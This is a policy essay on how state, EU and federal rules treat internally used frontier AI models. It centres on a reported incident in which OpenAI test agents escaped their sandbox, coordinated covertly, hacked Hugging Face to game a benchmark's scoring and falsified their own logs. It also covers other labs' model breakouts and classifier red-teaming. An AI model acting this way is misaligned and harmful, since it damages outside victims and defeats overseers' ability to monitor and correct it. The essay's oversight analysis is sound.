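A company that filed every three months from the day the law took effect would have sent its first summary around the end of March 2026. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for five weeks, and an accidental leak had just revealed the model's existence. The public does not know whether Anthropic filed a summary then or, if it did, whether the summary mentioned the model.

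### Has anyone filed, read or acted on a summary?

The Cal OES web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal that accepts both incident reports and internal-use summaries. The page quotes the statutory sentence on summaries but includes no guidance on what a summary should contain and no count of those received.

There is no known public evidence that any company has filed a summary, that any official has read one, or that the state has acted on one. This is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because large companies with legal departments generally meet simple filing deadlines and the law is meant to keep the filings out of sight. A company may also have mentioned its filings in a compliance document that went unnoticed. But the public record could look the same if every company had ignored the duty all year. The first annual report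 on incidents, due from 1 January 2027, may not settle the matter, since Cal OES does not have to mention the summaries in it.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the most substantial study of how California is applying SB 53. It describes the law as an attempt to produce evidence about AI risks so that legislators can make better rules later. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies have the power to verify what companies claim. The report says early choices, such as which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident information, will shape California's approach for years. It calls the law a critical first step, but says the state still needs better ways to evaluate models and a response to the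 possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

The working group recommended a policy that can fairly be called "trust but verify," but for internal use the Legislature enacted much less verification than trust. The September amendments removed the audits, and Cal OES gets a summary without the data behind it. Kwon and Casper conclude that officials must take companies' descriptions at face value. Cal OES may be gaining people who can ask better questions, since one of the report's writers, Michael Chen, now works there. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped to lead the governor's working group and now works at Anthropic, which the law regulates. Both worked on the report before they moved.

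Outsiders have been able to use SB 53 to challenge a developer when they could read its published documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argued that, because of this rating, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

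Whichever side was right, the Midas Project could make its complaint by comparing OpenAI's framework with what OpenAI had published about the model. If OpenAI had used the model only in-house, the framework would still have bound the company, but the group would have had nothing to compare the framework with, even if OpenAI had put the same facts in a confidential summary.

### The defence of confidential filing

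The best argument for confidentiality is that companies will say more in private. Lawyers and publicists review public documents with competitors, investors and headlines in mind. If the agency must keep a document secret, a company can admit in it that its monitoring failed, or that a test produced an alarming result nobody can yet explain. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic gave selected outside reviewers more detail on whether AI was speeding up its research than it was willing to publish. But those reviewers had agreed to examine the evidence and could have told Anthropic that it was inadequate. A company has less reason to be thorough with an agency that may not read its summaries.

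Companies also have to tell the truth in the summaries. The prohibition on materially false or misleading statements is not limited to public ones, so a lie to Cal OES can be penalized as heavily as a lie on a website. A voluntary letter to a regulator would not necessarily have this protection. But lies in the summaries are hard to detect. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Each of these works badly for a document that almost nobody can see. Journalists cannot check the summaries against what their sources tell them, and the Attorney General may not have them. An employee who knows that a model tampered with its own logs has some legal protection for reporting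 it, but probably does not know whether the company's summary left it out.

The summaries could still be useful in two ways. Because a company may be penalized for misleading the state, preparing a summary makes somebody there ask whether an assessment exists and is still accurate. This may improve companies' habits over time, although outsiders will not be able to tell. The summaries also give the state a dated record that the company cannot later rewrite. If an internal model caused a disaster in July, investigators could find out what the company had told Cal OES in March, even if nobody had read the summary when it arrived.

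This second benefit is valuable, but it comes only after something has gone wrong, whereas the committee wanted officials to learn about risks before release. A confidential filing could serve that aim too if the agency had to read it, could ask for the assessment behind it and could share it with the Attorney General. The Legislature could have required all of this without making the filings public. Confidentiality is therefore easier to defend than the law California passed. Governor Newsom said that the law "does a little, not enough", according to ARI. In November 2026, his administration recommended mandatory independent oversight through every stage of a model's development (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). OpenAI had called for amendments in August (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI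 safety laws*, Engadget, 2026).

By then the other half of California's reporting system, which officials do have to read, had failed to cover a serious case. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports for the San Francisco news site Mission Local that state officials decided the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for a reportable incident.

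## The Hugging Face intrusion: an internal test that outsiders discovered

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own models were the attackers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a break-in that AI agents carried out over a weekend. By then Hugging Face had shut the intruders out, told law enforcement and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, but it did not know which model was responsible. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or a freely downloadable model without safeguards. Most of the attackers were in fact copies of an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing.

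The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to find the limit of what its models could do. The agents left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July.

On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a security alert led OpenAI staff to unusual activity on their own research systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

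### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for about eight weeks. Its 26 August summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the accompanying technical report give most of the dates. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board where agents that were supposed to work alone could leave notes for one another. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they should not have been able to.

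On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A second alert on 5 July revealed that agents had taken over the shared software service that hosted the board. OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs, and its hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had built a new message board.

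OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Most disclosure rules assume that a company knows what its models are doing and may prefer not to tell. In early July an OpenAI executive could have answered an official's questions honestly and still given a false picture, because the team that had the relevant facts had not passed them on. OpenAI's accounts differ slightly on how much this mattered. Its summary says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says that they "could have".

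### Five weeks of disclosures

OpenAI (2026) first attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and "an even more capable pre-release model". Readers could reasonably have expected the second model to go on sale soon, with a system card. A week later, OpenAI clarified that this model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. No system card was coming, and without the intrusion the public would probably never have heard of the model.

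The same update said that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and that no model planned for upcoming release had helped exploit Hugging Face. The second statement was accurate but omitted an incident described in the technical report, in which a different internal model gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers on 19 July. That model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model at the time, though OpenAI stresses that the two had different later training.

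OpenAI described the intrusion into its own systems on 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. The talk was also the first public mention of the message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The 37-page technical report followed three weeks later. The public therefore learned in August about warnings from May and June, and only because OpenAI chose to include them.

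The attack on OpenAI's computers is much harder for anyone else to check than the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face has its own logs and can compare them with OpenAI's account. Evidence about OpenAI's research cluster comes from OpenAI and advisers it hired, including the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI's own information was also incomplete for a while. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the prototype's model family, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

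### What METR could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

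The investigation changed the public account of why the agents attacked. In July OpenAI had said that they were trying to obtain the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check whether they had obtained those answers legitimately. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In August OpenAI agreed that many agents had carried on after they had the answer.

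METR also found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small in scale. An outside investigator who relies on a company's logs may therefore have to consider whether the model, as well as the company, has altered them.

OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the observations in late May and the events of 19 July. It also did not assess the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the terms of the engagement, although METR says no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

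METR also acknowledges that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. The records were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call often unreliable. The report is still strong evidence of what the agents being tested did, but it explains little about why OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July or who approved that. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

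### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These duties apply even to developers with little revenue, unlike the duty to file internal-use summaries. But the law's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and the Hugging Face case falls outside at least three of its four categories.

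**Access to model weights.** A developer must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt, so this category does not apply, whatever the agents reached on OpenAI's computers.

The intrusion does not count as harm from a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The law's definition covers unsupervised cyberattacks, but only above a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face lost some private data and credentials and had to rebuild parts of its systems, which is serious for a company but far below that threshold.

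OpenAI lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, because hundreds of agents attacked another company for more than two days without OpenAI's knowledge. Under SB 53, though, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

The Legislature added some of these conditions late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September 2025 that amendments had narrowed "certain categories" of incident to those that actually result in harm. An online guide, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, identifies the categories as access to weights and loss of control. Under the earlier wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the intrusion. The amendment also means that if somebody stole a copy of the weights of a company's most dangerous model, the company would not have to report the theft under that category until a person was hurt.

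**Deception of the developer.** The remaining category does not require harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks the case may meet one or more of these conditions but finds it far less clear that it meets them all.

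METR found that agents falsified records they expected OpenAI's scoring system to read, which makes the deception condition fairly easy to satisfy. OpenAI could reply that an automatic scorer is not a control or monitor in the sense the Legislature intended.

The evaluation condition is more contentious. *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a July report by the public broadcaster KQED, treats the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading is too broad, because the exclusion applies to tests designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking of the assigned software and did not expect the agents to tamper with their records.

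The remaining question is catastrophic risk, where OpenAI has the better argument for not reporting. Agents that steal credentials to do well on a test are far from killing 50 people. But OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. A model that can break into Hugging Face could presumably break into a hospital. SB 53 does not specify how much the risk must increase before a developer has to report, and the developer makes the first judgement.

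If the case had qualified and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 27 June, when staff linked the agents' activity to the test, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. A confidential report to Cal OES on 12 July would not have helped Hugging Face much, but an earlier one might have if someone at the agency had read it and asked why the tests were still running.

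### "Did not meet the threshold"

The Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, said there that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. His reading of the law was defensible, but he gave it 16 days before METR published its evidence about falsified records, which bears directly on the deception category. Mission Local's article of 9 September, two weeks after METR's report, quotes the agency as saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

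At the hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Cal OES would struggle to find out. Members of the public can also submit incident reports, but the agency does not have to review them. On 16 July Hugging Face could have reported the intrusion, but not whose model was responsible, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to make every developer check its logs for a match. The two companies worked out whose model it was themselves, by comparing credentials.

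### Is a test internal use?

By Kwon and Casper's standard, the models taking ExploitGym were not deployed, because they were not doing useful work for the company. But OpenAI says a small number of its staff also used the prototype for internal research. Because of that use, an official who asked for a list of internally deployed models might have found the prototype on it, but still not have learned about the test. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents across several models in that test.

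SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development as well as its use, so an accident during a test can be a critical safety incident. But the confidential summaries cover only internal use, which the law does not define, so a company could reasonably argue that the dangers of its tests do not belong in them.

OpenAI made a similar distinction in its own monitoring. Before July, it monitored many of its large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations involved in this incident. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI improved the system after studying the incident. Still, it suggests that by treating evaluations differently, OpenAI left some of its riskiest activity with some of its weakest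 supervision.

Researchers deliberately provoke models into lying and cheating, and companies might run fewer of these tests if they had to report each success to the state. That justifies an exception for behaviour that stays within the test, but not for a model that gets out and attacks real computers, because the victim suffers the same damage whether or not the model was being tested.

### Letters, subpoenas and a lawsuit

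Other officials relied on older laws. Fifteen state attorneys general, mostly from Republican-led states, wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. They demanded that it preserve its records, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop the tests until it could show that they were safe. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a press release about the letter, says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, though OpenAI never released it. The mistake shows that even officials who are angry about an internal test tend to think in terms of products.

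California did not sign the letter, but its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had other leverage from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. He had helped approve the restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to a Politico story summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September, and sued OpenAI's foundation and its operating company in San Francisco on 16 November.

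The lawsuit rests on two grounds, neither specific to AI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also asks the court to end a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta is seeking court orders, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. That amount is far below SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, but the total depends on how many violations a court counts.

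California's lawsuit centrally claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. Most of the facts of the hacking are not in dispute, since OpenAI has described them at length. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and OpenAI's cooperation with Bonta's office.

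OpenAI has published far more about this incident than any law required, and punishing it for that could make other companies quieter. But according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and it had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested that allegation, and the two totals may not count the same things. If it is roughly right, the public knew of about a third of the incidents in a period when OpenAI was unusually open. Mission Local reports that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail".

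### If nobody outside had been hit

OpenAI would probably have discovered some of this without Hugging Face, because its own systems raised the alert on 19 July. Outsiders might not have learned of it, since OpenAI had already dealt with the June and July alerts without telling the public. It reported a flaw to the maker of the compromised software on 6 July, but a supplier can fix a flaw without learning everything a customer's agents did with it.

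An incident with an outside victim may still go unpublicized. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in September to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed it. Hugging Face was different because it had staff who could reconstruct an attack, a habit of openness, and a large audience that understood its account.

AI companies do disclose some internal incidents. The day before it admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In April, Anthropic had described Mythos Preview's escape in a test, along with other incidents. Both companies might eventually have mentioned July's events, perhaps in a paragraph of a later system card, but a prototype that was never going on sale would have given OpenAI no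 particular occasion to do so.

Within days of the Hugging Face story becoming public, Anthropic and Meta revealed that their own models had broken out in similar ways, and none of these cases triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local reports that models from both companies had gained unauthorised access to the working systems of outside organisations. OpenAI also disclosed that a mistake by Irregular, a company that tests its models' hacking skills, had let models reach the public internet. OpenAI's example may have prompted companies to search their logs, or to publish what they already knew.

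The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had by then documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigations. Pusateri's defence that every major lab has identified the same problem supports this proposal, because it implies that other companies also have incidents to log.

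California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but KQED notes that no comparable rule requires an AI developer to tell the public that its model hacked someone. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's research computers, OpenAI would have been both the developer and the victim. OpenAI says customer data was unaffected, so it would probably have had no legal duty to tell the public anything.

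## Reports and briefings to other governments

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, but only California's is in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, too late for either state to have demanded a report on Mythos Preview or the Hugging Face intrusion. The European Union has had rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, but it is unclear how far they apply to a model used only inside the company that built it. For now, officials outside California probably learn most of what they know about unreleased models from companies that choose to brief them or invite them to run tests.

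### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. She had complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act close to SB 53.

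Every three months, large developers covered by New York's RAISE Act will have to summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, as in California. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* identifies the recipient as a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Kwon and Casper expect the office to face the same difficulty as Cal OES, because it will receive a company's summary and not the evaluations behind it. Legislators repeated California's phrase about using a model "extensively" inside the company, again without defining it.

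Unlike Cal OES, the New York office has broad power to make rules, which it could use to define "extensively" or to require every summary to name the model and state how many people and agents use it. It can also pass reports to the state's attorney general, and it will be able to use the register of developers to identify which companies should be filing.

The act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, a limit that matters more for internal models than for released ones. A released model meets that test as soon as a New Yorker's employer buys it, but an unreleased model that staff in San Francisco run on servers in Texas might never meet it. A company could then have to send New York summaries about its commercial models but not about its strongest one.

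New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. If OpenAI's discovery on 27 June had counted as a critical safety incident, New York's deadline would have fallen on 30 June, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and California's would have fallen in the middle of the attack.

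It probably would not have counted in New York either. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide from an insurance publisher, gives a definition with the same conditions on loss of control and deception as California's. New York officials would have faced the same arguments as Cal OES, but twelve days sooner.

### Illinois

Illinois legislators also borrowed most of California's wording, but they added an outside check. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must send summaries of internal-use assessments to the state's emergency management agency every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must tell both the agency and the attorney general about the schedule. The confidentiality rule for internal-use reports binds both offices, which suggests that legislators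 expected the attorney general to see them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which fall into the same four categories as in California, to both offices within 72 hours, and both must review the reports.

The duty to send summaries has no start date of its own, so it begins when the Illinois act takes effect in January 2027. The duty to publish a safety framework begins a year later. During 2027, Illinois will require companies to provide summaries of assessments but no plan for making them. This gap probably has little practical effect, because a company large enough to fall under the Illinois law is also large enough to fall under California's, which already requires a framework.

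From 2028, a large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year to report whether it has substantially complied with the part of the act that covers frameworks, truthful statements and the summaries themselves. The auditor, who has no counterpart in California, should be able to establish whether the company sent a summary to the state and whether it made the assessments of internal use that its framework promised.

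The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

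An audit of this kind tests a company against its own framework. If the framework calls for a brief annual review of internal models, a company that does one passes. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, so the report could go further, but the legislators did not ask the auditor to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

Officials may not see much more of the audit than the public does. The act entitles them to the redacted report. A separate clause exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might sometimes obtain one. The summaries are also exempt from those requests, and the annual public report on incidents, due from 2029, need not mention them.

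Illinois will require developers to register each year and to identify their owners and contacts, but not their models. Under the version of the bill engrossed before final passage, the agency would publish a list of registered companies and could fine an unregistered one $1,000 a day. Violating the main duties would cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
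|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Receives internal-use summaries | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Register of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
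| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

A future federal law could undo some of this. Illinois will let a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the agency has designated as equivalent. The standard must match Illinois's requirements on incident reporting and audits, among other things, but the conditions do not include internal-use summaries. If Congress passed a qualifying law that did not require the summaries, companies could argue that they no longer had to submit them to Illinois.

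John Bailey defends the states' general approach in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. His argument is fair for published frameworks, which outsiders can compare with a company's conduct. It is weaker for internal use, because the most informative documents go to an agency in confidence and only Illinois will have anyone check them.

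### The European Union

European rules could also apply to internal use, though less directly. The EU's AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model from an AI system, which is a model together with the tools and interfaces that make it usable. The act covers a company that places a system on the market or puts it into service, and putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". Kwon and Casper think this can include a company that gives its staff in the EU an AI system to work with.

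The most relevant duties apply to models, and for models the act refers only to placing on the market. Kwon and Casper, however, point to Recital 97, in the act's explanatory preamble, under which a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff can rarely do real work with a model until someone has connected it to tools and servers, so on this reading most models in serious internal use would be covered.

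The same recital exempts a company's own model from the duties when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer would have some basis for arguing that automated research is such a process, although the better view is that a model writing the training code for next year's commercial model is essential to that product.

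The act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system goes into service, and systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that neither exemption should protect a company that uses AI to speed up the development of its products, though they acknowledge that the boundaries remain untested. A company that confines an unreleased model to its American offices could also argue that it has put nothing into service in Europe.

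Even where the rules do cover an internal model, European officials may learn little about it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies sign to show how they will meet their duties, calls for two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes in general terms how a company manages risk. The Model Report contains the information an official would need to judge a particular model, including its capabilities and detailed test results. Signatories must submit a Model Report when they place a model on the market, so Kwon and Casper conclude that for an internal-only system, officials would mainly receive the framework.

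Their two conclusions are hard to reconcile. If Recital 97 means that an internal model counts as placed on the market, a Model Report should be due for it. If no report is due, the recital has much less effect than they suggest. A company would have good reason to read "placing on the market" in its ordinary sense, and a preamble is a weak basis for requiring a broader reading.

Kwon and Casper trace the market condition to product regulation, where a report at the point of sale comes early enough. If a company has already used a model to run its own experiments for six months, a report at the point of sale comes late, and if the company never sells the model, there is no report.

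The Code is stronger than SB 53 on model changes and incidents. Signatories must update a Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it gained new tools or more computing power for reasoning, though the company still judges what is material. California has no equivalent requirement for purely internal changes. Signatories must also report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not they ever release it. The Hugging Face intrusion fits that description much better than it fits any of SB 53's categories, because a breach can be serious without anybody being hurt. It is still unsettled whether the Code applies to a prototype that its maker never meant to sell.

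### The federal bill

Congress has considered a more intrusive measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would let the Department of Energy ask for code and model weights, but officials would first need to know which developers to ask.

The bill may not cover a company whose models stay in-house. Its duty to cooperate applies to developers of advanced AI "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". Kwon and Casper think a company automating its own research would arguably qualify, if the research counts as commerce.

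Under their laws, New York and Illinois will know which companies to ask but will receive only summaries from them. Under the bill, the Department of Energy could demand nearly everything, but only from companies it happened to know about. Federal officials could identify some of those companies by consulting the states' registers, but they would still have to guess which models to request.

### Testing by agreement

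The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) already get access to some models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company gave both bodies several early versions of its constitutional classifiers, which detect and block attempts to get a model to break its rules. Testers attacked the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. They found a range of weaknesses, including openings for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. Anthropic used the results to strengthen the system.

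This work is useful and shows that a company can let officials handle unreleased technology without disaster. But the testers were examining defences against misuse by customers. Someone who spends a month attacking those classifiers learns how hard the commercial model is for a stranger to misuse, and much less about a version that staff use without the filters or what that version can reach on the company's computers.

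Some government organisations also tested Mythos Preview, but the public does not know which ones or what they concluded. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders could not check whether it covered models that companies intended to keep internal, when testing was supposed to happen, or what testers could publish afterwards.

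Even with generous terms, government testers would depend on the company's goodwill for access to the next model, and they could lose that access if they published a harsh report. METR's researchers admitted to a similar worry when they wrote about the Hugging Face attack. A public body with the legal power to demand access could worry less, but a voluntary agreement doesn't provide that power.

On 29 September President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies committed to internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the arrangement as self-regulatory. A company that broke its commitments would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no penalty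 under the Accord.

### The lattice-cryptography findings

In November 2026 Anthropic briefed the US government on an unreleased model's findings about lattice cryptography, and outsiders can reconstruct much of what happened. Lattice cryptography protects data with mathematical problems about regular grids of points in very many dimensions. Governments and companies are adopting it because large enough quantum computers could break most of the public-key encryption in use today.

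Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm for attacking some lattice problems, including the kind behind two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before it published the papers on 30 November. That summer, Anthropic had also given US government and industry partners advance copies of research that included an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature standard. It told HAWK's designers in June and published in July.

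The lattice result mattered more to theorists than to people protecting secrets. Against the standards as currently used, the new attack needs far more computation than known attacks, which are already too slow to be practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, explains why the attack is still an advance in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). If designers enlarged the standards' keys in a certain way, security against a quantum computer would rise much more slowly than experts had believed. The group put the computation currently needed at a number with at least 302 digits. It thought the attack would probably improve and advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards.

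Some members of the panel had received the drafts on 16 November, so they could question the work before the public saw it. After publication, any competent mathematician could check the results the models had found, but only those. The panel reported Anthropic's statement that it had found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers. Outsiders cannot verify such a statement from the papers, because the models may have tried and failed to find an attack, or the company may not have looked very hard.

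Two days after the papers appeared, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It said that unnamed AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in current use. On the same day, the NSA and two other federal offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Shao (2026), in *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough*, described the messages as confusing, with some reason, since many readers would have assumed that the NSA meant the lattice papers.

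On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice work. The companies said they had told the US government promptly and had consulted it closely about "what to disclose and when". They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

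On 30 November a reader could correctly learn that the lattice attack did not affect today's encryption, while Anthropic may already have known of other findings that did. The public could therefore have misunderstood the situation for five days even if every statement in the sequence was accurate. Officials who had received both briefings would have understood the difference at once.

| Findings | Who heard first | When the public heard | Could outsiders check? |
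|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice attack | Independent cryptographers and the US government, 16 November | 30 November, with full papers | Yes, the attack itself |
| Weaknesses in current encryption | The US government, on undisclosed dates | 2 December from the NSA; company names on 5 December | No |

The companies had a good reason to withhold their methods, since an attacker could use them before anyone had replaced the vulnerable systems. Their silence about dates is harder to assess, because a date might help a rival or a foreign intelligence service estimate how strong the models were at a given time, but it would also let outsiders judge whether the companies reported as promptly as they say.

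### What officials gain from a briefing

No reporting law would have produced this warning as quickly. A weakness in mathematics is not a critical safety incident, and a company could omit findings made during testing from its summary of internal-use risk. Even findings it included might have reached Cal OES three months later. The companies instead went to a government that employs some of the world's best codebreakers, who can ask follow-up questions the same day and discuss a dangerous method without putting it in a public file.

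The warning also led eight large technology companies to back the NSA's call, and Anthropic and OpenAI to bring the conversion of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who said that terrible scenarios were less likely as long as companies and government worked together.

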